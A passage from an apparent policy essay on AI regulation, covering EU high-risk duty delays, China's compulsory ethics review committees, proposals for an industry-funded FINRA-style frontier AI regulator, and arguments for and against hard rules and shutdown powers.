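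Europe has also delayed its duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start applying in August 2026. An amendment moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as face recognition, recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

The delay would matter if the camera company sold its system to a European police force. The Act already bans police from using live face recognition in public places, except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Scanning every passenger against a general watch list would probably be illegal. But that ban applies to the police, and each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies. The company's duties to manage risks and test the system's accuracy don't start until December 2027. If the launch is six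 weeks away, the engineer can tell her manager that the customer may be about to break the law, but she can't yet rely on the company's own duties under the Act.

### China's compulsory committees

Chinese law gives some ethics committees the veto that most corporate ethics boards lack. Under national rules that took effect in December 2023, companies, universities and research institutes that work in ethically sensitive areas of AI must set up a review committee of at least seven members, including people from outside the organisation. Researchers can't start a project that requires review until two-thirds of the committee members present approve it.

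Riskier projects also need a second review by outside experts. These projects include algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous systems that make decisions affecting safety or health. In August 2025 the industry ministry published a draft of more detailed rules for AI, which kept the committees and the second review.

This is an approval rule like the one for American research on people. The organisation still chooses most of the committee's members and employs many of them, which leaves the committee open to the same pressure as any internal board. The second review helps because the company's managers don't control the outside experts. But including public opinion shows that a state can use ethics review to protect its own authority. A Chinese developer might need approval for a system that spreads criticism of the government, which many people elsewhere would consider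 harmless or even valuable.

### A FINRA for AI

In the United States, several AI companies would prefer a regulator that their industry pays for. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects them and can fine them or bar individuals from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA and reviews its rules, as the Cato Institute explains.

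FINRA's penalties work because brokerage firms have to belong to it. A broker whom FINRA bars can't simply go back to work at another member firm, whereas a software developer who leaves the ACM can keep working. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, lists compulsory membership among the model's essential features, along with industry funding and a government supervisor that can overrule the body.

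Thomas proposed such a body for AI in April 2026, and Google adopted the idea in June. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for independent technical experts to review advanced models under federal supervision (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). He also wanted the body to be able to slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan, with the SEC as supervisor (Fortune, 2026).

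On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026).

By late September the plan had lost its most important feature, government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, so the three companies intended to go ahead without that oversight. They hoped to launch the authority by early 2027 to set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and to certify outside auditors. The reports didn't specify any enforcement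 powers.

Without a law behind it, the new authority couldn't make Meta join, or stop a member from leaving to avoid a fine. Most large developers already belong to a voluntary group, the Frontier Model Forum, which Lawfare notes also lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. A voluntary body could still gain some power if customers insisted on its approval. Thomas suggests that the federal government could buy AI only from companies that follow approved standards, which would make leaving expensive.

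Thomas's own design goes much further. The new body's staff would inspect how companies train and monitor their models, and a model would have to pass safety tests before anyone used it, even inside the company. The body could order extra tests or closer monitoring, while the government supervisor would handle large fines and suspend models already in use. Safety officers at the companies might need a licence from the body to sign off on tests. The design would combine a veto, sanctions and a licence, but it needs an act of Congress.

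### Why critics want a public regulator

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, doubts that industry self-regulation is enough. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he stresses the need to make AI laboratories take decisions in the public interest. He and Blair Levin had already argued, writing for Brookings, that without enforceable common standards there would be a "race to the bottom", in which some companies cut corners and everyone else bears the consequences.

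A company that delays a model to test it further can lose customers to one that doesn't. If the careful company can't be sure that its rivals face the same rule, it has a reason to test less, even if they would all prefer to test more. A voluntary body can help only while the most reckless developer chooses to stay in it.

In *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers*, Wheeler (2024) called licensing developers impractical and anti-competitive, and instead recommended a dedicated regulator that would develop and enforce standards.

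Better testing wouldn't remove the need for enforcement. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a requirement to fix the problems they find. An auditor certified by the new authority might discover that a model deceives its users, but someone still needs the power to block its release.

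### The case against hard rules

Defenders of self-regulation reply that governments are too slow. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that advanced AI develops faster than federal agencies make rules. Pay is another obstacle, since Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, which Congress is unlikely to let an ordinary agency pay. A regulator that can't hire people who understand the models may have to believe what the companies tell it.

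Hard rules can also cover the wrong things. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". SB 53 has the same weakness, because its threshold of 10²⁶ operations measures how much computing went into a model and not what it can do. Legislators had also pictured an incident that killed or injured people, but the first big one, the Hugging Face hack, did neither. This is a good reason to update definitions regularly, and SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates, but a voluntary body could have made the same mistake.

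The companies may also capture the regulator, so that it serves them instead of the public. They know the most about the technology, can afford the best lobbyists and may welcome rules that are expensive for smaller competitors. SB 53 supports this worry, since its maximum penalty fell by 90% before it passed. But capture seems an even greater danger for a body that the companies design and pay for. Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board, as FINRA does with 12 public governors to 10 from the industry. He would fund the body through a charge on computing providers, so that no single developer could threaten its budget.

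A private regulator faces legal objections too. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Thomas tries to avoid one problem, handing government power to a private group, by requiring the supervisor to approve every rule. But this requirement would also make the regulator slower and more exposed to politics, which its supporters want to avoid.

Companies may still face government restrictions when there are no formal rules. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Thomas writes that informal negotiations later ended both restrictions. The government showed that it could stop a model, but it did so without a standard that developers could have read beforehand.

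California may soon create a more predictable power of this kind. In November 2026, a report commissioned by Newsom recommended letting the state issue emergency shutdown orders, place independent monitors inside AI laboratories, and limit AI systems' work on building their own successors. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January. A shutdown order would give California the veto that SB 53 left out, although an official would still have to learn of the danger in time to use it.
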